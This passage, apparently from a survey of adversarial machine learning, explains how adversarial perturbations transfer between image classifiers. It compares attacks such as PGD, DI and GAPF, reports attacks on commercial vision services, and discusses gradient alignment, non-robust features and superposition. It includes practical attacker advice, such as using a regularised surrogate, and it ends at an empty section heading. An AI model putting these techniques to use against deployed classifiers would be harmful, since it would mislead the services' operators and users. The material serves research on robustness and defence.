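Random resizing, known as DI, dates from 2019. Researchers have since proposed several attacks that vary the input in other ways, and claimed that these improve on earlier methods. Zhao and colleagues found that many of these claims rest on unequal comparisons, because the newer attacks averaged the gradient over several copies of the image while the older ones used a single copy.

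The number of copies an attack uses can change which attack looks better. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, an attack called VT, which adds random noise, succeeded on 68.62% of images with 20 copies, while DI succeeded on 65.38% with one copy. When DI also used 20 copies, it succeeded on 76.46%.

Zhao and colleagues then gave five input-variation attacks five copies each and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often these attacks caused an error, along with results for PGD, momentum and GAPF. GAPF trains a separate network to generate perturbations. The last column gives the typical size of the change, in brightness levels, calculated from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios.

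| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 10.0 |
| Momentum | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 14.6 |
| Random resizing (DI) | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 10.2 |
| Shifting (TI) | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% | 10.3 |
| Scaling pixel values (SI) | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% | 10.5 |
| Adding noise (VT) | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% | 11.1 |
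| Mixing in another image (Admix) | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% | 10.4 |
| Trained generator (GAPF) | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 72.5% | 13.7 |

DI beat all four of its successors on all four victim models, and the most recent successor, Admix, did worst. Part of the progress reported in the later papers therefore came from extra computation. The later techniques may still have value, because Zhao and colleagues tested each one by itself, while the original papers often combined several.

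Zhao and colleagues explain the ranking by how strongly each variation changes the surrogate's response. Resizing the picture changed the raw score of the top class by 0.23 on average, while shifting the picture changed it by 0.0017 and the other three variations had smaller or negative effects. Greater input variety probably helps, but this measure accounts for only part of the ranking. Adding noise changed the score less than scaling pixel values did (0.000091 compared with 0.00039), yet attacks that used noise transferred better to every victim.

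Attacks with momentum transferred best within about 10 steps, and further steps sometimes lowered the transfer rate while the attack continued to fit the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting transfer against the number of steps, since a comparison at one arbitrary number may test one attack at its peak and another well before or after its own.

Attackers can also tune the surrogate for transfer. One method, IAA, adjusts a ResNet-50's activation functions and the weight of the connections that skip layers. This raised transfer to DenseNet-121 from 79.6% to 99.5% but lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on the test images from 100% to 34.9%. As with the traffic signs, the more accurate classifier was the worse surrogate. Adversarial training also changes the surrogate, and its effects depend on the victim.

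### Equal budgets, unequal visibility

All the attacks in the table had the same max-norm budget of 16 levels, but some used more of it than others. A typical PGD perturbation changed the pixel values by about 10 levels, and one with momentum changed them by almost 15. CDA, another trained generator, changed them by 15.7 on average. Some of momentum's advantage over PGD may therefore come from making larger changes. Larger changes cannot explain DI's advantage, since its changes were hardly larger than PGD's.

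Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks on five measures of image quality, including colour difference and structural similarity. By these measures, nearly every transfer attack was easier to see than PGD, and the generators, which transferred best, were among the most visible. The researchers also asked 10 graduate students to pick the higher-quality image in 3,000 pairs of altered images, and the students rated the generators' images worst. The students all knew about adversarial examples, and the pairs came from only 10 photographs, so the study is weak evidence of whether an unsuspecting viewer would notice the changes.

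The errors can also reveal an attack. Almost all the images altered by CDA received the label "harp". A sudden rise in one label should make the classifier's operator suspicious, even if nobody looks at the images.

### Attacks on commercial classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested their method on Clarifai's classifier without knowing its architecture, its training data or its full list of labels. They did not query it to build the surrogates. They submitted 100 targeted examples made on VGG-16 and 100 made on an ensemble of four networks, and judged the returned labels themselves.

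Of the examples made on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the true content, and 2% received labels close to the target class. For the ensemble, the figures were 76% and 18%. For example, an image of a pug perturbed towards "sea lion" received the labels "sea seal" and "ocean", and an image of a rose hip perturbed towards "stupa", a Buddhist monument, received "Buddha" and "temple".

The 76% is hard to interpret because the ensemble's perturbations had a distortion of about 30 levels, and Liu and colleagues report no test of equally strong random noise on Clarifai. Some of the errors may therefore come from damage to the picture. The 18% is smaller but more convincing, because random noise would be unlikely to make the service label a pug as a marine animal. The attacker still loses much of the control over the label, since about three out of four examples that misled the service did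 not bring it near the intended one.

Zhao and colleagues tested their attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels images, using 100 altered images per attack. PGD changed the service's top label for 55% of the images, momentum for 61%, DI for 65%, Admix, which did badly elsewhere, for 67%, and GAPF for 94%. With so few images, differences of a few points could be chance, but GAPF's lead over PGD is too large to be.

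These rates are not directly comparable with Clarifai's. Zhao and colleagues did not attempt targeted attacks on the service and counted any change in the top label. A service that returns several labels for a picture may replace one correct label with another. Ilyas and colleagues claimed a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision in 2018, but they produced it by querying the service.

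## Why perturbations transfer: aligned gradients

Momentum, random resizing and ensembles can raise the transfer rate only if the surrogate and the victim have some weaknesses in common. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation of why they do:

1. Models trained for the same task learn similar functions.
2. The input gradients of similar functions point partly in the same direction.
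3. A step along the surrogate's gradient therefore raises the victim's loss too.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" suggested that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the data, so the direction of the perturbation that fools it also hardly changes.

However, functions with similar values can have very different gradients. Adding a ripple with a height of 0.001 that repeats every 0.001 barely changes a function's values, but it changes the slope by up to about 6. Two networks could therefore agree on every photograph and still have unrelated input gradients, so researchers have to measure whether the gradients are aligned. If they are, a short calculation gives the perturbation's effect on the victim's loss.

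### The first-order result

Let gₛ and gᵥ be the input gradients of the surrogate and the victim at the same input. A small perturbation r changes the victim's loss by about r·gᵥ. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, consider an attacker who takes a step of L2 size ε along the surrogate's gradient, so that r = ε gₛ/‖gₛ‖. The victim's loss then rises by about

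r·gᵥ = ε × (gₛ·gᵥ)/‖gₛ‖ = ε × ‖gᵥ‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine is the gradient alignment, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a white-box attack the surrogate is the victim, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε × ‖gᵥ‖. The alignment is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that a transfer attack keeps.

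For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and the victim's is (5, 0). Both gradients have norm 5, and their alignment is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0)/(5 × 5) = 0.6. A step of size 0.1 along the surrogate's gradient is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the victim's loss by 0.06 × 5 = 0.3. A white-box attacker's best step of the same size is (0.1, 0), which raises the loss by 0.5.

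For a sign step under the max norm, the fraction of the white-box effect that a transfer attack keeps depends on how often the signs of the two gradients agree, with each pixel weighted by the size of its entry in the victim's gradient. If the signs agree on pixels that carry 55% of the total weight and disagree on the other 45%, the attack keeps 10% of the effect.

### What a small alignment is worth

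A cosine of 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees, is much more alignment than chance would usually produce in a space with many dimensions, where random directions are typically much closer to right angles. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) gives the typical alignment between a gradient in d dimensions and a random subspace of k dimensions as √(k/d). For a single random direction (k = 1) and a 224 × 224 colour picture (d = 150,528), this is about 0.0026. A surrogate with an alignment of 0.1 therefore gives the attacker about 39 times the effect of a typical random step of the same length.

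The transfer attack still has only a tenth of the white-box effect, so the attacker needs a step about ten times as long to raise the loss by the same amount. Usual budgets are large enough for this, since Carlini and Wagner's white-box attacks needed changes of only about one brightness level and many transfer experiments allow 16.

The same calculation helps explain why ensembles work. Suppose four surrogates have gradients of equal size, and the gradients of any two of the five models (the surrogates and the victim) have an alignment of 0.1. The sum of the four surrogate gradients then has an alignment of about 0.18 with the victim's gradient, because the parts the surrogates share add up while the rest partly cancels. Each further surrogate adds less, and the alignment cannot exceed √0.1, or about 0.32.

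Some evidence suggests that the linear approximation is a useful guide to attacks on real networks. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricted PGD to random k-dimensional subspaces of the d-dimensional input space. For a linear two-class model, the success of an L2 attack with budget ε should depend only on ε√(k/d), so an attack that can use 1% of the dimensions should do as well as an unrestricted one with a tenth of the budget. The image classifiers tested followed this rule closely. These were not transfer attacks, but the result suggests that a restricted attack's success depends largely on how much of the gradient it can use.

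### Do the models make the same mistake?

If two networks both resemble one linear classifier, a perturbation should push both towards the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and giving those that fooled it to two other models. One was a softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes, and the other was an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a learned centre.

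The softmax regression gave the maxout network's wrong label to 54.6% of these examples, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. Much of this gap exists because the RBF network made fewer errors. When Goodfellow and colleagues counted only examples that both the maxout network and the model compared with it had misclassified, the softmax regression gave the same label as the maxout network on 84.6%, and the RBF network did so on 54.3%.

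An agreement of 84.6% is far above the one in nine expected from random wrong answers, as one would expect if the maxout network behaves much like a linear model. The RBF network's figure of 54% is harder to interpret. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax regression on 53.6% of their shared errors, and Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that it is partly linear itself. But without the rate of agreement on ordinary errors, one cannot tell how much of the 54% comes from the perturbation. The difference of 30 percentage points between the two models is better evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the errors that transfer.

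They also trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their starting weights and other random choices during training, and averaged their predictions. Perturbations computed on the whole ensemble raised its error rate to 91.1%, and those computed on a single member still raised it to 87.9%. If each network's weaknesses came from the random choices in its own training, averaging should have removed most of them.

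### Counting shared directions

The gradient is the best direction for a small step, but other directions may also work. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions raise the loss enough to cause an error. If the attacker needs only a fraction α of the largest possible rise, each direction must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so there can be at most 1/α² such directions, or 25 when α = 0.2.

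For two fully connected MNIST networks and an L2 budget of 5, "The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the victim. Random perturbations of size 5 from the space spanned by these directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the paper found 15.18 directions on average, of which only 2.24 transferred, though random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the victim 63% of the time.

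The networks share a space of many dimensions at an L2 budget of 5, but the number of dimensions depends heavily on the budget. If the loss were linear, doubling ε would halve α and allow four times as many directions. A budget of 5 is large for MNIST. It comes to about 0.18 per pixel, roughly three times the minimal distortions in the 2013 experiments.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried searching only within the region around each image where the surrogate is exactly linear. The search found adversarial examples for 93% of the images, but only 17% of them transferred, compared with 95% for a plain step along the gradient. The shape of the surrogate's linear region seems specific to that network, while the direction of its gradient is largely shared.

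Tramèr and colleagues next measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries lie. From each test image, they moved in three directions: an adversarial one, one towards the nearest image of another class, and a random one. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one. In the adversarial direction, for example, one neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image and 0.32 from a second network's boundary. An attacker who goes slightly past the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the victim's too. When a support vector machine was the surrogate, the gaps were much larger, probably because of how the researchers had implemented it.

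One perturbation in their tests used no surrogate model. They took MNIST's 3s and 7s, averaged the images of each digit, and shifted every image by an L2 distance of 4 in the direction from its own class average to the other. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. All four models were therefore sensitive to a direction computed from the data alone, though the convolutional network was much less so.

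### A task on which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues then asked whether transfer must occur whenever two accurate models are both vulnerable. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier on the 3s and 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples made for one of them fooled the other.

They then added an artificial mark to two central pixels of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, so their product always identified the class, though neither pixel did alone. The quadratic classifier relied on the mark, but the linear classifier did not use it because it cannot multiply two pixels.

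An ordinary gradient step fooled the linear classifier, and altering the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred, and fooling both classifiers required combining the two. The mark is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real data set behaves like this. Even so, the example disproves the general claim, because two models that learned the same task from the same images had different weaknesses.

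### Gradient size, alignment and variability

The first-order formula includes the size of the victim's gradient as well as the alignment. Demontis and colleagues added a third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given point changes when the surrogate is retrained on a different sample of data. If it changes a lot, an attack may find a point where the loss is high for only one version of the surrogate.

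They trained several types of classifier, including support vector machines, logistic regressions and small neural networks, to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The victims and surrogates learned from separate sets of 5,900 images each. Each type of classifier had a complex version, with little or no regularisation, and a simpler one with more regularisation. They repeated the experiment ten times with different splits of the data.

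Under white-box attacks with an L2 budget of 1, the simpler version of each classifier type had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors than the complex one. The simpler versions were also better surrogates. The p-values for both comparisons were below 0.01 for all five types. With ten repetitions, this means that every repetition gave the same result. Attacks crafted on surrogates trained on a fifth of their data transferred about as well.

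For each pair of models, they also compared the alignment with the victim's error rate under the transfer attack divided by its error rate under a white-box attack. By the formula, the two should rise together, and the correlation between them was positive and statistically significant.

The second experiment used Android apps, described by 5,000 features such as permissions and suspicious web addresses. The attack could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any. Simpler victims again resisted better, with p-values below 0.01 for all five types of classifier. Attacks built on simpler surrogates transferred better, with p-values below 0.01 for three types. For logistic regressions and neural networks the p-value was 0.02, which corresponds to the simpler surrogate doing better in nine repetitions out of ten.

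Demontis and colleagues also used photographs of faces, but only to study poisoning, not perturbed inputs to a trained model. In that experiment, simpler and more complex surrogates did not differ reliably, with p-values from 0.11 to 0.75.

The digit and malware results fit the theory well, but regularisation made the surrogates' losses less variable and, on average, their gradients better aligned, so the experiments don't show how much each change contributed to transfer. The tests also covered two-class problems and fairly small models. The practical advice for attackers is to use a heavily regularised surrogate. Regularisation may also help explain why some less accurate surrogates in earlier experiments transferred better than more accurate ones.

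*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the cosine between gradients, a measure of their alignment, almost perfectly predicted transfer between several defended versions of LeNet, a small image network. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) changed the alignment deliberately, by training a version of VGG-16 whose gradients were misaligned with those of the ordinary network. When both networks were attacked with perturbations made on other architectures, the altered network made fewer errors for every combination of attack and surrogate. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the extra training may have changed more than the angle between the gradients.

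### Gradients almost at right angles

Larger models pose the most serious challenge to the 2014 explanation. Liu and colleagues measured the cosines between the gradients of their five ImageNet networks and found that all were close to 0. They concluded that the explanation does not hold for models of this size. Yet their attacks transferred well, including a single step along one network's gradient, which is the attack in the derivation. With a distortion of about 23.5 brightness levels, that step fooled the other networks on 75% to 93% of images, while random noise fooled them far less often.

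These results are compatible if the alignment is small but not zero. A cosine of 0.02 would count as close to 0, but it is about eight times the typical cosine between two random directions. A distortion of 23.5 levels is also large. The measurements show that these networks are not all close copies of one linear classifier.

At such distances, aligned gradients may matter less than how close the models' decision boundaries are to each other. On Liu and colleagues' map of one photograph, the boundaries nearly coincided. The map also showed a small hole in the region that VGG-16 classified correctly. The other networks had no such hole, so a perturbation that ends there fools only VGG-16.

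Aligned gradients cannot explain transfer to decision trees. A tree's output is constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. On the handwritten digits, the attacks by Demontis and colleagues still transferred well to random forests, which combine many trees. One tree labelled an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise, and the attack changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it crosses many such thresholds. The forests were much more robust on the Android data, where the attack could change only a few features.

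Two studies from 2026 also show that the model or attack with the highest alignment does not always transfer best. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared models that estimate the direction of motion, rather than classifiers. Some imitated the visual system of a fruit fly, and the others were ordinary convolutional networks. Gradients were more alike among the fly models, with an average cosine of 0.14, than among convolutional networks of the same size. When all models had the same perturbation budget, perturbations transferred 61% of the time between fly models and 50% of the time between convolutional networks. When Dhawan instead gave each surrogate the smallest budget that fooled it, perturbations transferred less often between fly models (15%) than between convolutional networks (29%).

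*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) compares attacks on radar classifiers. Once the optimisation had levelled off, VMI-FGSM almost always had a higher cosine with the victims' gradients than SSTA did, but SSTA transferred better. The researchers suggest that VMI-FGSM found narrow, steep places where the models' losses happened to coincide. That is plausible, since a cosine measured at one point doesn't show how far around it the alignment extends.

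### What happens in larger steps

The first-order result assumes that the victim's gradient is constant along the step. The proofs in *TRS* (2021) allow it to change by at most β per unit of distance, where a smaller β means a smoother model. The rise in the victim's loss can then differ from ε × ‖gᵥ‖ × cos θ by up to βε²/2.

If the victim's gradient has norm 1, the alignment is 0.1 and β is 0.5, a step of 0.1 should raise the loss by 0.01, with an error of at most 0.0025. A step of 1 should raise it by 0.1, but the error can be as large as 0.25, so the loss may fall instead. The possible error grows faster with step length than the predicted rise does, which makes the prediction less reliable for transfer attacks with a small alignment, because they need a long step.

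The error can also help the attacker. If the gradients are perpendicular, the first-order rise is zero, but the loss may still go up by βε²/2. Training models to have perpendicular gradients therefore does not prevent transfer unless the models are also smooth. *TRS* gives a lower bound on the transfer rate that rises with the alignment, but the bound uses the worst alignment over all inputs and labels. One input with opposed gradients can make it useless for real networks, so the bound is more useful for understanding how alignment relates to transfer than for predicting a rate.

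In Liu and colleagues' map, moving an image against VGG-16's loss gradient took it out of the correct region much sooner than moving it in a random direction, even though moving against the gradient should make the correct label more probable. They attribute this to curvature, meaning that the gradient changes direction as the distortion grows.

A single average cosine can also hide which pixels matter. Wang, Zheng and colleagues object that it treats every pixel as usable by the attacker, even though models trained to resist attack have gradients close to zero at many pixels. They prefer to compare the pixels an attacker can exploit in each model.

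Gradient alignment also does not explain where the similarity comes from. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended strongly on which two detectors were paired. It suggests two possible sources of alignment. Detectors built on the same pretrained network may inherit its sensitivities, and detectors with different architectures may learn the same patterns from shared data. The study did not measure gradients, and a high cosine similarity between them would not have shown which source was responsible.

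## Why perturbations transfer: shared predictive features

Two networks may have similar gradients because they have learned the same patterns from similar data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many of these patterns are real regularities that people cannot see. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label just as well. An attacker who alters the texture may fool every model that relies on it.

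### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after the attacker has made the worst change the budget allows:

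E[ min over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + r) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if this worst-case average is negative, meaning the attacker can make the feature point to the wrong class.

Suppose the input x₁ averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A second input, x₂, averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, the usefulness of x₁ is 0.71 and that of x₂ is 0.89, so x₂ is the better predictor. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.125 can lower the first value to 0.62 or the second to −0.22. At this budget, x₁ is a robust feature and x₂ is a non-robust one.

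If the two inputs are independent within each class and follow bell curves, the most accurate classifier has the score x₁ + 40x₂ and is right 98.7% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 84.1% of the time. But a perturbation of about 0.125 moves a typical example, (1, 0.1), to the boundary of the more accurate classifier, while reaching the other classifier's boundary takes a perturbation of 1. Ignoring x₂ would lower accuracy here, unlike in the earlier example of a tilted boundary, where x₂ was always 0 in the data.

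### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features should lead to the right answers:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class t for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list. Under the fixed rule, birds become cats and deer become dogs.
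3. Perturb the image towards t with 100 steps of PGD and an L2 budget of 0.5, which is about 2.3 brightness levels per pixel value.
4. Replace the image's label with t.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. For example, a picture that still looks like a bird is labelled "cat". The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "insect".

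| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, every training image labelled "cat" was a perturbed picture of a bird, yet the new network recognised many real cats. The perturbations must therefore have contained features that real cats also have.

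The fixed rule is the stricter test. With random labels, an image's visible content is almost unrelated to its new label, although the perturbation can add a faint trace of the visible features of class t. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that a network can gain a little accuracy from this trace. Under the fixed rule, the visible content predicts the new label perfectly, and a network that relied on it would classify real birds as cats. When the researchers shifted the test labels by the same rule, the new network scored only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the hidden patterns than on the visible ones.

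The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 classes in the nine groups are dogs. If the test set keeps those proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58%, although neither way of relabelling encourages that answer.

As a control, the researchers computed the perturbations using an adversarially trained network, which should make little use of non-robust features. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with the fixed rule. The network trained under the fixed rule scored 65.5% on the shifted labels, so this time it had learned to label birds as cats. Perturbing and relabelling images is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

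They also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each CIFAR-10 image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as the original. A network trained in the ordinary way on these rebuilt images classified 85.4% of normal test images correctly, and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. A network trained in the same way on the original images scored 95.3% without an attack and 4.5% under attack. When the researchers used an ordinary network to rebuild the images instead, a network trained on the results scored 87.7% without an attack and 0.8% under attack. Vulnerability therefore depends on the patterns in the training data as well as on the training method.

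### From learnable features to transfer

If different networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that changes those features should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. When an architecture scored higher on ordinary test images after this training, adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 also fooled its normally trained version more often. The relationship held when they counted only targeted attacks that produced the target class.

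This is to be expected if some architectures learn ResNet-50's features more readily than others. But the evidence is only five points on a graph, and an architecture similar to ResNet-50 could do well on both measures for other reasons. The relabelling experiment is stronger evidence. It shows that a perturbation made on one network can contain information about the target class that is valid for real images, which would explain why a second network often makes the same error.

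Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that every adversarial example works this way. The results also do not show that ordinary networks rely mainly on non-robust features, since the networks trained on relabelled images were far less accurate than ordinary ones.

The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is also too broad. It includes x₁ + 10x₂ in the tilted-boundary example, even though x₂ carries no information. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that the definition is vacuous because one can build such a feature for any data set. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows these combinations, but reply that a network trained only on them would not have recognised ordinary images. The reply is convincing for their experiment, but it means the evidence for informative non-robust features comes from the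 accuracies, not the definition.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, along with ten more ResNet-18s that started from different random weights. He then searched within the budget for the perturbation that minimises

L(θ, x + r, t) + average over i of L(θᵢ, x + r, y)

Here θ denotes the parameters of the network under attack and θᵢ those of the i-th additional network. The first term moves the attacked network's prediction towards the target class t, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct label y, whereas an ensemble attack tries to fool all the networks at once.

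He tested the results on a newly trained ResNet-18 and then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. The L∞ budget was 8/255, and the L2 budget was 2.5, five times the original experiment's. The last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images.

| Attack | Reaches t on the attacked network | Reaches t on a new network | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
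|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations work almost as well as PGD's on the attacked network, but they hardly transfer, and a new network trained on images containing them learns nothing useful about the target class. It learns from the visible content instead and classifies birds as cats.

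The perturbations' failure to transfer is not very surprising, since the search was explicitly designed to avoid fooling ten networks of the same architecture. Their failure as training data is more informative because the search was not directly designed to cause it. However, the second term may have added hidden features of the original class to each image, which would have made the shifted labels easier to learn. The perturbations may therefore still contain some features.

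One network can therefore have two kinds of adversarial example for the same image and budget. Some perturbations add patterns that predict the target class in real data, and these tend to transfer. Others exploit details of a single network's decision boundary and fail on other networks. Ordinary PGD follows the whole gradient, so it probably mixes the two. That would explain why extra steps on one surrogate can make an attack stronger against that surrogate but weaker against other models. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) suggests that slightly robust surrogates help because their perturbations alter many features that networks share, instead of a few fragile ones.

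Nakkiran also gives an example where the data intuitively contain no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images, and it was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its prediction for almost every test image. The network became vulnerable because it bent its decision boundary around the mislabelled images.

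In a response published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist but say that fixing them would leave the vulnerability caused by useful features. They also say his non-transferring examples support the link between features and transfer, because a new network learns nothing from these examples, which matches the trend the group had found across architectures. They are right about the main point. They also argue that PGD does more than leak a few non-robust features into an image, since networks in their experiment learned the hidden patterns better than the visible ones. Nakkiran's L∞ result is less favourable to this argument, because the network trained on PGD images scored 40.4% on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the correct ones.

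### When two models make different mistakes

If two models rely on the same features, a perturbation should push both towards the same wrong class. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens. They used only images that both models classified correctly and perturbations that fooled the surrogate, then recorded whether the victim was still correct, made the same mistake as the surrogate or made a different one. They tested three ten-class data sets: CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing.

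Most of the victims' errors were the same as the surrogate's, which is evidence for shared features. The rate of identical mistakes also correlated with the rate of all mistakes at above 0.99, but this is weaker evidence, because identical mistakes made up most of the total and the two rates were bound to move together.

Even when two networks trained on STL-10 had the same architecture and starting weights, a one-step targeted attack caused them to make different mistakes about 20% of the time. Larger perturbations increased the number of identical mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones, which suggests that weak perturbations were not the only cause of the different mistakes.

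Waseda and colleagues propose that one perturbation can contain non-robust features of several classes, which models weigh differently. Suppose a perturbed picture of a cat contains 3 units of "dog" features and 2 units of "frog" features. A model that gives dog features a weight of 1 and frog features a weight of 0.5 finds more evidence for a dog (3 against 1), while a model with weights of 0.4 and 1 finds more evidence for a frog (2 against 1.2). Both models are fooled by features they share, but they give different answers. The researchers report evidence that examples causing different mistakes can contain features of both wrong classes.

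This extends the theory sensibly but makes it harder to refute, because shared features can now explain both agreement and disagreement between models. Testing the theory would require predicting, before the attack is run, the second model's answer from the features that model uses.

How a model learns may also determine which features it shares with others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares networks trained on labels with networks trained in other ways, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture or matching different views of it. Non-robust features that were useful to networks trained in one way were not useful to those trained in another, and adversarial examples transferred poorly between them. If the usefulness of these features depended only on the data, they should help networks trained in any of these ways. A more cautious version of the theory is that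 networks share non-robust features when they learn similar tasks by similar methods, as most models in transfer experiments do.

### More features than dimensions

Another explanation starts from how a network stores what it has learned. Each layer represents an input as a list of numbers, called activations, and many researchers think that a concept such as "fur" corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) shows that small networks can store more than n features by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

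Suppose a network stores five features in two dimensions, as arrows from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.31. When only one feature is present, with strength 1, the network also reads each of its neighbours at 0.31, an error called interference. In general, if feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length 1, the reading for feature j is

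aⱼ + the sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ)

Interference does little harm as long as few features occur together, since the network can ignore weak readings. But an attacker can choose combinations of features that natural inputs rarely contain. Suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker changes each of them by 0.05 in the direction that raises the reading for j. These small changes add up, as in the linear explanation, and the reading rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Changing feature j itself by 0.05 would raise it by only 0.05.

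Elhage and colleagues tested this in networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. They perturbed each input by up to a tenth of the average input's L2 norm. Vulnerability to these perturbations more than tripled as superposition developed, and closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. They measured an attack's success by the increase in reconstruction error rather than by wrong labels, because the networks were not classifiers.

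Elhage and colleagues also suggested how superposition could explain transfer. Their small networks tended to store features that occur together at right angles, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. If real networks also arrange features by which ones occur together, two networks trained on similar data would have similar interference, and a perturbation that exploits it in one would work in the other. They were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

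### Changing superposition and robustness

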